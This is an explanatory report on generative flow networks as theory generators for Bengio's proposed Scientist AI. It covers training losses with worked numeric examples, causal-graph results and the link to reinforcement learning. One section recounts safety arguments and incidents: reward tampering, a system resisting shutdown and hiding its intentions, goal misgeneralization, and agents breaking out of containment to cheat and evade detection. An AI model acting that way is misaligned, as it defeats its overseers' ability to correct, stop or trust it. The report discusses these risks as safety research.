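# GFlowNet Theory Generators: How They Are Trained and Whether They Are Agents

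## What is a theory generator, and why ask whether it is an agent?

A theory generator is the part of an AI system that proposes explanations for data. Given measurements of ten genes in a few hundred cells, it might propose that gene A switches on gene B and that B suppresses C. On the next run, it might propose a rival explanation in which C acts on B. In AI safety research, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and founder of the non-profit LawZero, has proposed with co-authors a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without any preference about how the world turns out. A theory generator is one of its two main parts. Bengio's group named the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, as a candidate method for training the theory generator. A GFlowNet is a neural network that builds an object one step at a time and learns to produce each finished object with probability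 proportional to a score.

Bengio's group wants to get away from reinforcement learning agents, but its method, the GFlowNet, also chooses actions and learns from a reward. Judging how much this resemblance matters requires a few terms from machine learning and statistics.

### Policy, reward and posterior

A *policy* is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. A chess program's policy, for example, takes a board position and returns a move. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as one for a won game and zero for a lost one. *Reward-maximizing reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error to make its expected total reward as high as possible, so a chess program trained this way comes to favor moves that tend to win. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of September 2026, Bengio compares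 this process to animal training and notes that rewards adjust the network only during training, but the network later keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Bengio explains that when researchers write that such a system "seeks" or "tries" something, they are using shorthand for this mechanism and making no claim about consciousness.

In statistics, the *posterior over theories* is the probability of each theory given the observed data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes it proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood is how probable the theory makes the data. The prior measures the theory's simplicity and shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down.

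A coin example shows how the two factors trade off. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, and the only two theories are that it is fair and that it lands heads 80 percent of the time. The observed sequence is about 6.9 times as probable under the biased-coin theory. But suppose that theory takes two more bits to state, so its prior is a quarter of the fair-coin theory's. The posterior odds are then about 1.7 to 1 in favor of bias, or a 63 percent probability that the coin is biased.

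*Amortized inference* means doing most of the work of such calculations once, during training, instead of repeating it for every new question. A network trained on many thousands of simulated coin-toss records can estimate the posterior for a new record in a single pass.

### The proposal of February 2025

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues described in February 2025 has two components. A *world model* generates causal theories that explain the observed data, each with a weight. An *inference machine* answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to those weights. For the coin, the question might be whether the next toss will come up heads. The biased-coin theory gives a probability of 0.80, the fair-coin theory gives 0.50, and the weighted average is about 0.69. A system that used only the higher-weighted theory would answer 0.80.

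The gap between 0.69 and 0.80 illustrates the safety case for averaging. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, Bengio and colleagues want the system to report a substantial probability of harm. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a network that assigns all its probability to the harmless explanation scores just as well on the data.

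The two components also learn from different data. The world model learns from observed data, while the inference machine could in principle learn entirely from synthetic data simulated by the world model. The hope is that such a system would need far less real data than one trained end to end. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that the evidence for this is mixed. Systems with an explicit model dominate in games, where the rules are given, but have generally done less well where they had to learn the model first.

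The trouble is that exact averaging is out of reach. In symbols, with T for a theory and D for the data, the posterior is

P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / Z

where Z is the sum of P(T′) × P(D | T′) over every possible theory T′. The forecast for an answer y to a question x is then the sum, again over every theory, of P(y | x, T) × P(T | D). With two theories this is a minute's work. But take theories that are merely diagrams of which variable influences which, with no loops. Four variables allow 543 such diagrams, and ten variables allow more than four quintillion. The 2025 proposal sets no limit on the length of a theory at all, so its sum has no last term.

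A learned sampler is attractive because it avoids computing Z, which requires a sum over all theories. The numerator, prior times likelihood, involves one theory at a time and is often manageable. If a sampler produced theories in proportion to the numerator, one could draw a few hundred and take a plain average of their forecasts. GFlowNet training aims to produce such a sampler by using the numerator as the reward. The search through the space of theories happens during training, and afterwards each new theory takes only a short run of the network.

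Bengio and colleagues mention GFlowNets twice, as one of several candidate methods for approximating the posterior over theories and as a possible tool for training the inference machine. They caution that researchers had so far tried these methods only on short theories from narrow domains, which a network far smaller than the leading AI models could write out, and that nobody had shown how to scale them up.

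In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio traces the proposal to 2023, when private laboratories' rapid progress toward human-level AI led him to change his research. The same post describes the explanations as structured chains of thought that act as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that account for the observed facts. Those facts include what people say, which the system would treat as evidence about the speakers rather than as true. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* The system's intended uses have stayed fairly stable since then: helping scientists find hypotheses, assisting research on safer AI, and above all serving as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

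### Why the proposal avoids agency

Bengio and colleagues define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. They think current training could produce agents with the wrong goals through imitation of human text, because people wrote that text in pursuit of their own goals, or through reward maximization. The second route bears directly on the theory generator.

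Part of the worry is that rewards imperfectly capture what people want. A system rewarded for reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases could score perfectly by eliminating all life. This is an exaggerated example of a familiar problem. When a measurable proxy correlates with the real aim, optimizing the proxy helps at first, but past some point the correlation breaks down and further optimization does harm. On this account, a more capable optimizer is more dangerous because it passes that point sooner.

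A correct reward does not remove the problem either. In a 2022 experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues, which the 2025 proposal recounts, an agent in a video game received a reward only for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end anyway.

The most extreme version of the worry is *reward tampering*, in which a system takes control of its reward mechanism. The theory of reinforcement learning places that mechanism outside the agent's environment. For a general-purpose agent acting in the real world, however, the reward is a value in a computer's memory, and that computer is part of the environment. An agent following the policy with the highest long-run expected reward would then overwrite the value and keep it at the maximum. Because people might notice and switch the machine off, the agent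 would also prevent shutdown, and would conceal its intentions until it could do so reliably. Self-preservation and gaining power thus become *instrumental goals*, which are goals that help achieve almost any other goal. Bengio and colleagues base the central step of this argument on a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, which holds under assumptions that they call mild.

This argument concerns optimal policies, but training finds only approximate ones. A system that never had the chance to tamper during training would have to infer that tampering would increase its reward. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but reply that a system with sufficient knowledge of computing and machine learning could make the inference. They also point to weak forms of tampering by leading models in scenarios that experimenters had set up for the purpose. By September 2026, Bengio could also cite incidents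 outside such scenarios, in which AI agents broke out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. These incidents are hard to attribute to reward maximization alone, since the models had also learned from human text, and Bengio presents his account of the causes as a set of hypotheses. Even if the argument is not conclusive, it explains why a safety researcher would look for a design that avoids reward maximization.

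### A non-agent that acts and collects rewards

For the ten genes, the theory generator starts from an empty diagram and adds one arrow at a time. Each arrow is an action drawn from a learned policy. The training procedure computes the reward, prior times likelihood, only when the diagram is complete, and it has to use that one number to adjust how the policy makes all the earlier choices. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. The same problem arises in training a chess program when the only feedback is the result of the game.

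The system proposed as an alternative to agents therefore contains a component that takes actions, receives a reward and learns from delayed feedback. The 2025 proposal also defines a policy as the strategy by which an agent achieves its goals or maximizes its rewards, and gives the example of a neural network that outputs actions. Read literally, this definition would make anything with a policy an agent. Yet the proposal calls the Scientist AI non-agentic, partly because its only "actions" are computing probabilistic answers. That describes what the whole system gives a user, but leaves open how to describe the sequence of choices by which the generator arrives at a theory.

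Bengio and colleagues explain what they see as the difference by likening ordinary training to reward maximization, which can settle on any one policy that scores well, and Bayesian training to reward *matching*, which searches for all the ways the reward can be high. A theory generator trained by reward matching would produce the 63 percent theory 63 percent of the time and its rival the rest of the time. Whether this is a difference in kind or a variation within reinforcement learning is a technical question that can be answered.

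How GFlowNet training differs from reinforcement learning is a separate question from whether the trained generator is an agent that should worry anyone. Reinforcement learning can produce a perfect tic-tac-toe player, which has a goal in a thin sense and threatens nobody. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues observe that a language model trained only to model human text, with no reward, can be used in a goal-directed way once someone writes goals into its input and puts suitable software around it. Whether GFlowNet training counts as reinforcement learning therefore does not settle whether the generator is dangerous.

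Whether a theory generator is an agent depends partly on what "agent" means. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree along three dimensions: the range of available actions, goal-directedness and intelligence. The answer also depends on what determines the reward. A score computed from a fixed dataset creates very different incentives from a score that rises when something happens in the world, even if the learning algorithm is identical. LawZero has since made this distinction a formal requirement called consequence invariance.

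### The project in late 2026

The design and the names of its parts have changed since 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a Predictor, which assigns a probability to any statement, and an Explainer, which suggests unobserved statements worth considering for a given query. In this report's terms, the Predictor is the estimator and the Explainer is the theory generator. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, makes the same division and uses the names estimator and generator.

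The generator now has a smaller role. In 2025, the world model was to produce theories with the right posterior weights. In 2026, the Explainer proposes a small set of statements, sometimes with a structure that links them, and the Predictor then supplies the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to make computation more efficient and deny that it is an independent source of truth.

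Most of this exists only as a specification. The 2026 paper proves a bound, under stated assumptions, on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but it reports no experiments. It gives requirements for *contextualization*, the step that rewrites training text to keep "someone claimed X" distinct from "X is true", but no finished algorithm. It defines the Explainer and sets some conditions on what the proposals must include, but does not commit to a training method. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the Predictor, leaves the Explainer to later posts. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), mentions experiments the team proposes to test its assumptions.

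Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is under way and that the team is evaluating each component at increasing scales. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. But few results from these efforts are public. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page instead examines whether existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families can detect disturbances to their own internal activity.

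GFlowNets have almost disappeared from the text. The overview describes the generator without mentioning them. In the 2026 paper, the name appears only in the title of a 2022 study by Deleu and colleagues on learning causal structure, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an early implementation of training toward the Bayesian posterior. They also cite 2024 work by Hu and colleagues that applies GFlowNet training to language models, but for its similarity to chains of thought. LawZero may be leaving the choice of method open, or it may have moved to another method that it has not yet described. The published papers don't establish which. They describe the Explainer's role, but no procedure for training it has been published. The GFlowNet training procedure is public, and there are small working examples that sample causal diagrams from an approximate posterior.

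## How does a GFlowNet build a hypothesis and learn which steps to take?

*GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory of GFlowNets for any object that can be built piece by piece, such as a molecule or a graph. An example with two claims illustrates most of that theory.

Suppose a theory may include claim a, claim b, both or neither. For each of the four theories, multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale so that the numbers come out round: 1 for neither claim, 2 for a alone, 2 for b alone and 5 for both. (Rescaling all four by the same factor leaves the posterior unchanged.) These numbers are the rewards R(x), where x stands for a finished theory, and their sum Z is 10. The target is

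P(x) = R(x) / Z

so a correctly trained generator proposes the empty theory 10 percent of the time, a alone 20 percent, b alone 20 percent, and both claims together 50 percent.

### Partial theories and the flow through them

The generator begins with the empty theory, its *start state*. At each step it either adds a claim or takes the *stop action*, which turns the current partial theory into a finished one. These steps can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each partial theory and an arrow for each possible step. With two possible claims, a and b, arrows run from the empty theory to {a} and {b}, and from each of these to {a, b}, so two paths lead to the theory with both claims. Every point also has an arrow for stopping. Since no step removes a claim, a path never returns to an earlier point.

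If the generator chooses steps in proportion to the total reward still within reach, it overcounts a theory that has two paths to it. From {a} it can reach rewards of 2 and 5, a total of 7, and the same holds for {b}. Stopping immediately gives a reward of 1. The sum of 7, 7 and 1 is 15, which counts the 5 twice. The generator would therefore propose the theory with both claims two thirds of the time instead of half.

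The remedy is to divide the 5 between the two routes. A *backward policy*, P_B, gives the probability that a partial theory was reached from each of its possible previous states. The set {a, b} can be reached from {a} or {b}, and the simplest backward policy gives each a probability of one half, so each route gets 2.5.

This gives the *flow*, F, which is the unnormalized probability mass that passes through a point or along an arrow. Of the mass that reaches {a}, 2 units stop there and 2.5 go on to {a, b}, so F({a}) = 4.5. The same goes for {b}. The flow through the start state is 1 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 10, which is Z. *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) compares this to water in a network of pipes. Ten units enter at the start, divide at each junction and leave through the stop arrows in amounts equal to the rewards.

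The *forward policy*, P_F, is what the generator actually uses to build theories. It sends the flow at each point onward in the right proportions:

P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

where s is the current partial theory and s′ the next one. For the two claims this gives:

| Partial theory | Reward for stopping | Flow | P(stop) | P(add a) | P(add b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
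| {a} | 2 | 4.5 | 0.444 | – | 0.556 |
| {b} | 2 | 4.5 | 0.444 | 0.556 | – |
| {a, b} | 5 | 5 | 1 | – | – |

Multiplying the step probabilities along each path confirms the result. Each of the two paths to both claims has probability 0.45 × 0.556 = 0.25, so their total probability is 0.50.

This calculation started from the finished theories and used all their rewards. With 30 optional claims, there would be more than a billion theories, too many to fill in the table. A neural network therefore has to learn the forward policy from a sample of construction paths and generalize to partial theories outside that sample. Bengio and colleagues state in the 2021 paper that if high-reward objects share some pattern, the network can guess where others lie. If they are scattered at random, a GFlowNet should do no better than Markov chain Monte Carlo, an established family of methods that explores the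 space by changing one candidate slightly at a time.

### Turning balance into a loss

Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a number that is zero when the flows are right and positive when they are wrong. The common losses are all based on the fact that no flow appears or disappears between the start and the stop arrows. They differ in how much of a path they cover at once.

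*Flow matching*, the original version, covers one partial theory. What flows in must equal what flows out, including the reward for stopping there:

L_FM(s) = [log( inflow(s) / (R(s) + outflow(s)) )]²

In the table, 4.5 units of flow enter {a}, where 2 stop and 2.5 continue. An untrained network that guessed a flow of 1 for every arrow between partial theories would have 1 unit entering {a} and 3 leaving, giving a log ratio of −1.10 and a loss of 1.21. Using the log ratio keeps the large flows near the start from outweighing the small ones near the end. The drawback is that both sums run over all neighbors of a partial theory, and a large graph has a great many.

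*Detailed balance* covers a single arrow and avoids those sums. One can compute the flow along an arrow from either end:

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

For the arrow from {a} to {a, b}, the left side is 4.5 × 0.556 and the right side is 5 × 0.5, and both come to 2.5. The loss is again the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. For a stop arrow, the right side is the reward.

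*Trajectory balance* covers a whole path from the start state to the stop action. If one multiplies the detailed-balance equations for all the arrows on a path, the flows at the intermediate points cancel:

Z × (product of all P_F on the path) = R(x) × (product of all P_B on the path)

L_TB = [log( left side / right side )]²

The network needs a forward policy, a backward policy, and one adjustable estimate of Z, but it no longer has to estimate a flow for every partial theory. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if this loss is zero on every complete path, the forward policy samples exactly in proportion to reward.

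The proof starts by adding up both sides of the equation over all paths that end in a given theory x. The backward probabilities of those paths sum to 1, since x must have been built along one of them, so the right side becomes R(x). The left side becomes Z times the total probability of producing x. Hence P(x) = R(x)/Z. Since the probabilities P(x) sum to 1 over all theories, the learned Z must equal the sum of all rewards.

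That sum is what made exact Bayesian averaging impossible, and the network estimates it without adding up the terms. But the theorem's guarantee is for zero loss on every path. Training on a large space visits only a tiny fraction of the paths and never gets the loss to exactly zero, so in practice the theorem gives only a reason to expect a good approximation. Tests are needed to show whether the approximation is good.

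### One update, worked through

Suppose an untrained network chooses uniformly among the available steps, and its estimate of Z is 1. It builds the path a, b, stop. The first step had three options, the second had two, and at {a, b} only stopping remained, so the path had probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6. The target on the right side is the reward, 5, times the backward probability, 1/2, which equals 2.5. The log ratio, or *residual*, is log(0.167/2.5), about −2.71, and its square gives a loss of about 7.3.

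 The minus sign means that the network produces this path too rarely for its reward.

Gradient descent changes every adjustable quantity in the direction that shrinks the loss. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the residual is log Z, plus the log probability of each forward step, minus the log of the target. Log Z and the log probabilities have equal weight in this sum, so a residual of −2.71 makes gradient descent raise the estimate of Z, the probability of adding a first, and the probability of adding b after a. The probability of the final stop cannot change because stopping was the only option.

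With a learning rate of 0.1 and a separate adjustable score for each option, this one update raises the estimate of Z from 1 to 1.72, the probability of adding a first from 0.33 to 0.46, and the probability of then adding b from 0.50 to 0.63. The residual on the path shrinks to −1.61 and the loss falls from 7.3 to 2.6. The probability of adding b after a is now above its correct value of 0.556, because this path carries no information about stopping at {a}. Updates on the path that adds a and then stops lower this probability.

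The sign of the residual reverses when the network produces a path too often. Suppose the estimate of Z had reached its correct value of 10 while the choices were still uniform. The path that stops at once would then carry 10 × 1/3 = 3.33 units against a reward of 1, giving a residual of +1.20. The update makes stopping at once less likely, even though the empty theory has a positive reward, because the update depends on the reward relative to how often the network already produces the theory. When the path a, b, stop has its correct probability of 0.25 and Z is 10, both sides equal 2.5, the residual is zero, and the path causes no further update. Even the theory with the highest reward stops gaining probability once its probability matches its share of the total reward.

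### Credit assignment and partial paths

The same path also shows why the choice of loss matters. Let a detailed-balance network start from uniform choices and a guess of 1 for every flow. On the path a, b, stop it has three residuals:

- Adding a gives log(1/3), or −1.10.
- Adding b gives log(0.5/0.5), or 0.
- Stopping gives log(1/5), or −1.61.

They add up to −2.71, the trajectory-balance residual, but each applies to a different arrow. The reward of 5 affects only the last arrow, where it raises the estimated flow through {a, b}. The middle arrow receives no correction because the two wrong estimates at its ends happen to agree. The correction at the first arrow lowers the estimated flow through {a}, which should rise from 1 to 4.5. Later updates correct this, but information about the reward moves back only as fast as the estimates along the path improve. That can take a long time on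 a path of 50 steps.

Whitammer and colleagues introduced trajectory balance to speed up this credit assignment, and in their tests on grids, molecules and sequences it trained faster than the two local losses. But its feedback is noisy, because a single number is used to correct every step in a path, including steps that were fine, and only the average over many paths separates good steps from bad ones. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Detailed balance gives steady feedback that depends on the network's own imperfect estimates, while trajectory balance avoids that bias but has high variance.

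Subtrajectory balance lets the designer choose a point between detailed balance and trajectory balance. *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022) applies the balance equation to every stretch of a path, with an estimated flow at each end, and averages the resulting losses using weights set by a parameter λ. The three-step path has six such stretches: three single arrows, two pairs and the whole path. As λ approaches zero, only the single arrows count, which is detailed balance. As λ grows without limit, only the whole path counts, which is trajectory balance.

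### Paths from any source

The balance equations hold for each path separately, however it was produced, so a GFlowNet can learn from paths that its current policy would rarely take. Training paths usually come from the policy itself, a flattened version of it that makes unlikely steps more probable, occasional random steps, and stored earlier paths. Training can also use a theory already known to be good, by taking it apart with the backward policy and then following the resulting path in the forward direction.

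The freedom holds only if every path has some chance of turning up in training. If the two-claim generator were trained only on the two paths to {a, b}, a policy that always proposes both claims, with Z estimated at 5, would satisfy the balance equation on each of them: 5 × 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The loss would be zero, but the generator would never propose the other three theories, which should make up half of its output. In the 2021 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a similar warning about training only on a dataset of high-reward examples.

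A low training loss is therefore weak evidence unless we know which paths it was computed on. In a large space, a path with a nonzero chance of being sampled may still never appear in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a second GFlowNet could look for paths on which the first has a high loss, and *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) pursues that idea. Niu and colleagues argue, however, that techniques for steering training toward high rewards help to find the best objects but may not help to match the whole distribution.

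*Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) lists insufficient exploration, slow convergence and unstable learning among the current problems with GFlowNets. It reports that GFlowNets often fail on simple distributions with several peaks, even in fairly small spaces, and proposes dividing the space among several samplers.

### Many policies, one distribution

The credit in the two-claim example need not be split equally. Suppose the backward policy assigns the whole reward of {a, b} to the route through {a}. The flow through {a} becomes 2 + 5 = 7, and the flow through {b} becomes 2. The generator now begins with a 70 percent of the time and with b 20 percent of the time. It adds b after a with probability 5/7 and always stops after b. It still produces the finished theories with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5.

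Any other split works as well, so infinitely many pairs of forward and backward policies produce the same distribution. Once the backward policy is fixed, however, only one forward policy balances it, at least for partial theories that receive any flow. This limits what one can infer from a single step. The 70 percent preference for starting with a is not evidence that a is the better claim, because the two claims have identical rewards and the preference results from how the flow was split between construction orders.

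Designers can choose the backward policy to make learning easier. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) proposes one that gives more credit to parts that many high-reward objects share, so that construction tends to pass through those parts. Designers can also train the backward policy together with the forward one. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues, 2024) notes that this can speed up training but can also make it less stable, and proposes a separate training rule for the backward policy.

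*On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues, October 2026) tests how much the order matters, using strings whose last symbols are sums of earlier ones, apart from a little noise. A generator that fills in the early symbols first only has to learn the addition rule, while one that starts at the other end has to learn much harder conditional probabilities. With the early symbols first, all ten training runs converged, after 8,575 iterations on average. When the researchers swapped seven early positions with seven late ones, one run in ten converged within the limit of 100,000 iterations, and none did when they split credit equally over all orders.

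Their own method learns an order during training, partly by favoring nearly deterministic backward policies. It converged in four of five runs, averaging 67,800 iterations with the failed run counted as 100,000. That is far better than an equal split but about eight times slower than the convenient order supplied by hand. On Sudoku, the hardest task they tried, learning the order was no faster than using a simple fixed order. So the theorem holds for the perfect solution whatever the construction order, but the order can greatly affect the chance of getting anywhere near that solution.

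### A generator of causal graphs

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DAG-GFlowNet, the best-documented GFlowNet that generates something like a scientific theory. It proposes directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), the loop-free diagrams of arrows between variables used in the gene example. A DAG specifies which variables depend directly on which others, and under further assumptions its arrows stand for causes.

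DAG-GFlowNet builds a graph following the two-claim pattern, but adds arrows instead of claims. It starts with all the variables and no arrows, and each step either adds one arrow or stops. A graph with k arrows can be built in k! different orders, which is more than 355 trillion for 17 arrows. DAG-GFlowNet splits credit equally among the possible previous steps.

To prevent cycles, the program keeps a table of forbidden arrows, called a mask. The mask forbids adding an arrow that is already in the graph, or an arrow from X to Y when a chain of arrows already leads from Y to X. The policy gives forbidden arrows a probability of zero, and the program updates the mask after each step, so no graph it produces contains a cycle. Some other methods only discourage cycles. In one of the study's tests, 1.5 percent of the graphs from one such method, DiBS, contained a cycle.

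The reward is

R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G)

where P(G) is the prior probability of graph G and P(D | G) is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data averaged over all possible strengths of the arrows. The formulation has lasted. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026), an overview from September 2026, still presents the same reward as the natural choice for sampling graphs from a posterior.

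Two features make the learning problem easier than it would be for theories in general. Every partial graph is already a legitimate theory with a reward of its own, so the flow through it must equal R(G) divided by the probability of stopping there. Substituting this into the detailed-balance equation removes the flows altogether:

R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P_F(stop | G) = R(G) × P_F(G′ | G) × P_F(stop | G′)

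The two-claim example satisfies the same equation. For the step from {a} to {a, b}, the left side is 5 × 0.5 × 0.444 and the right side is 2 × 0.556 × 1, and both equal 1.11.

It also helps that the logarithm of the reward is a sum with one term per variable, and each variable's term depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Adding an arrow to Y changes only Y's term, so the program can quickly compute how much each new arrow improves or worsens the score. The network therefore gets feedback on every step instead of a single number at the end. This would not work for a theory in ordinary language, because its first half may have no meaningful score.

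The network has two outputs, one for the probability of stopping and one for choosing the next arrow. It learns from a stored collection of earlier steps, mixed with some random ones.

### How accurate it was

Five variables can form only 29,281 possible graphs, so the exact posterior can be computed by listing them all. Deleu and colleagues generated 20 random five-variable networks, drew 100 data points from each, and trained DAG-GFlowNet on each dataset. They compared its samples with the exact posterior on three kinds of feature: whether an arrow runs from X to Y, whether a chain of arrows leads from X to Y, and whether Y belongs to the set of variables that shields X from the influence of all the others. DAG-GFlowNet's probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones for all three.

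This is good evidence that the training procedure does what the theory predicts when the space is small. It says less about generalization, because a network can visit a large share of 29,281 graphs during training. For 20 variables, no exact answer was available, so Deleu and colleagues compared the samples with the graph that had generated the data. Across 25 datasets, the results were competitive with those of Markov chain Monte Carlo and other established methods. The team also ran tests with 50 variables.

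DAG-GFlowNet did less well on real data. A well-known dataset records the levels of 11 proteins in individual immune cells, and biologists have an agreed reference graph for it with 17 arrows. From 853 measurements, DAG-GFlowNet sampled graphs that differed from the reference in 22.9 places on average, while an empty graph would differ in 17. It scored 0.541 on a measure of how well a method ranks true arrows above absent ones, where 0.5 is chance. Its six competitors scored between 0.479 and 0.548.

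All the methods did about equally badly, so the sampler is probably not the main problem. Deleu and colleagues caution that the reference graph may be neither realistic nor complete. The prior and likelihood may also fit these cells poorly, in which case the posterior could be misleading even if the method samples from it accurately.

A second test on the proteins gives a better view of the sampler. It used 5,400 measurements, including some from experiments in which researchers had disturbed particular proteins. Earlier work had computed the exact posterior probability of each arrow from these data. On the ranking measure, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700, better than a standard Markov chain method (0.665) but well short of the exact probabilities (0.816). Deleu and colleagues also noted that their method may have difficulty with larger datasets.

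### Successors and the size of their theories

A graph shows that one variable acts on another but not how strongly. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the approach so that a single GFlowNet samples both the graph and the strengths of its arrows, which makes each sample a theory that can produce numerical predictions. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, a review by Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), proposed using such samples to plan research by choosing experiments for which the sampled theories predict different outcomes. Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), brings together the general theory and the work on causal graphs.

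By 2025, learning causal graphs had become a standard test for new GFlowNet training methods. The software library *gfnx* (2025) includes a version much like the 2022 experiment, with 20 random networks, 100 data points from each and an exact posterior for comparison. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* compares three methods on graphs of 5 to 13 variables. None was consistently better than the others on graphs of up to eight variables, and differences appeared only on larger ones.

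In 2026, Niu and colleagues tested their samplers on up to 15 variables, which allow about 2.4 × 10⁴¹ graphs. At 10 and 15 variables, they could no longer compare the samplers with the exact posterior, so they estimated the mismatch from small batches of graphs and measured the average reward and variety of the best 100 graphs. Four methods found graphs of similar variety, but only the two that borrow most directly from policy-gradient reinforcement learning matched the distribution well by the estimated mismatch. Subtrajectory balance, the standard loss in the comparison, converged more slowly.

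*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes a method that uses expert judgments to refine a collection of candidate graphs. On the protein data, the refined graphs were closer to the reference when the initial candidates came from a trained DAG-GFlowNet than when the method began from a simpler starting point. The generator only has to propose good candidates here, because a separate procedure reweighs them. LawZero's 2026 design divides the work between Explainer and Predictor in a similar way.

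Other kinds of neural network handle far larger graphs. *CauScale* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a causal-discovery network that works with up to 1,000 variables after training on graphs of up to 500. Its mean average precision, which measures how highly it ranks the true arrows, was 99.6 percent on data similar to its training data and 84.4 percent on data of a different kind. But these scores measure how well the network recovers one correct graph. A network can do this without representing the rival graphs that fit the same data, which researchers sample from a posterior to capture.

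## Is GFlowNet training a kind of reinforcement learning?

For about two years, GFlowNet training was not considered reinforcement learning, except in a special case. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio et al., 2021) introduced GFlowNets as a way to propose varied candidate molecules for drug discovery. Bengio and colleagues modelled the flow-matching loss on temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that corrects each estimate using the estimate one step later. But they argued that reinforcement learning would give the wrong distribution. The best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning builds the highest-scoring molecule every time. *Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning* spreads its choices, but they showed that it favors molecules that can be built in many different orders.

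They were right about the method as people then applied it. In 2023, other researchers found that changing the reward removes the bias completely. With that change and a fixed backward policy, training a GFlowNet is the same task as solving an entropy-regularized reinforcement learning problem.

### The bias toward theories with many construction orders

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness at every step. The bonus is the *entropy* of the policy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the available options. It is zero when one option has probability 1 and largest when all options are equally likely. The policy then maximizes

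expected sum over steps of [ reward + λ × H ]

where λ sets how much randomness is worth. Researchers knew the solution before GFlowNets existed: each complete path gets a probability proportional to exp(total reward on the path / λ). Suppose λ is 1 and the only reward is log R(x), paid when the generator finishes theory x. Since exp(log R(x)) = R(x), every path then has a probability proportional to the reward of the theory at its end.

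But this holds for each path, and a theory may have several. These extra paths cause the double counting described in the previous section, where the two-claim generator proposes both claims with probability 10/15 instead of 5/10. Bengio and colleagues proved that, in general, the probability of proposing a theory x is proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths that construct x.

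The error becomes enormous with causal graphs. A graph with ten arrows can be built in 10! orders, so it would get about 3.6 million times its proper weight relative to the empty graph. An eleventh arrow would multiply the weight by another 11, whether or not the data supported it. This bias toward complicated theories would work against a prior that favors simple ones.

The bias vanishes if every object has exactly one path, as when a program writes a text from left to right. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio and colleagues) concluded that the two methods are equivalent only in this case. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) adds the case in which every object has the same number of paths. If a generator fills in six variables in any order, each finished assignment has 6! paths, and the common factor cancels. Neither case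 covers theories of different sizes, because they have different numbers of paths.

### The correction that removes the bias

Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, refuted the claim that the equivalence stops at the one-path case. Their construction keeps the same partial theories and the same steps, and takes any fixed backward policy P_B. It then sets the rewards as follows:

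- A step that extends partial theory s to s′ earns log P_B(s | s′).
- Stopping with the finished theory x earns log R(x).
- The entropy weight λ is 1, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

The optimal policy for this problem is the GFlowNet's forward policy. The optimal *value* of a partial theory s is log F(s), the logarithm of its flow. This value is the expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses from s onward under the optimal policy.

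A probability is at most 1, so log P_B is zero or negative and acts as a penalty. The penalty is larger where many routes meet. If credit for a causal graph is split equally, the k-th arrow adds a penalty of log k. The total penalty for a graph with k arrows is log k!, which exactly cancels the effect of having k! construction orders.

The proof takes a few lines. On average, the entropy bonus at a step equals −log P_F for the step taken, so the value of a policy at the start is

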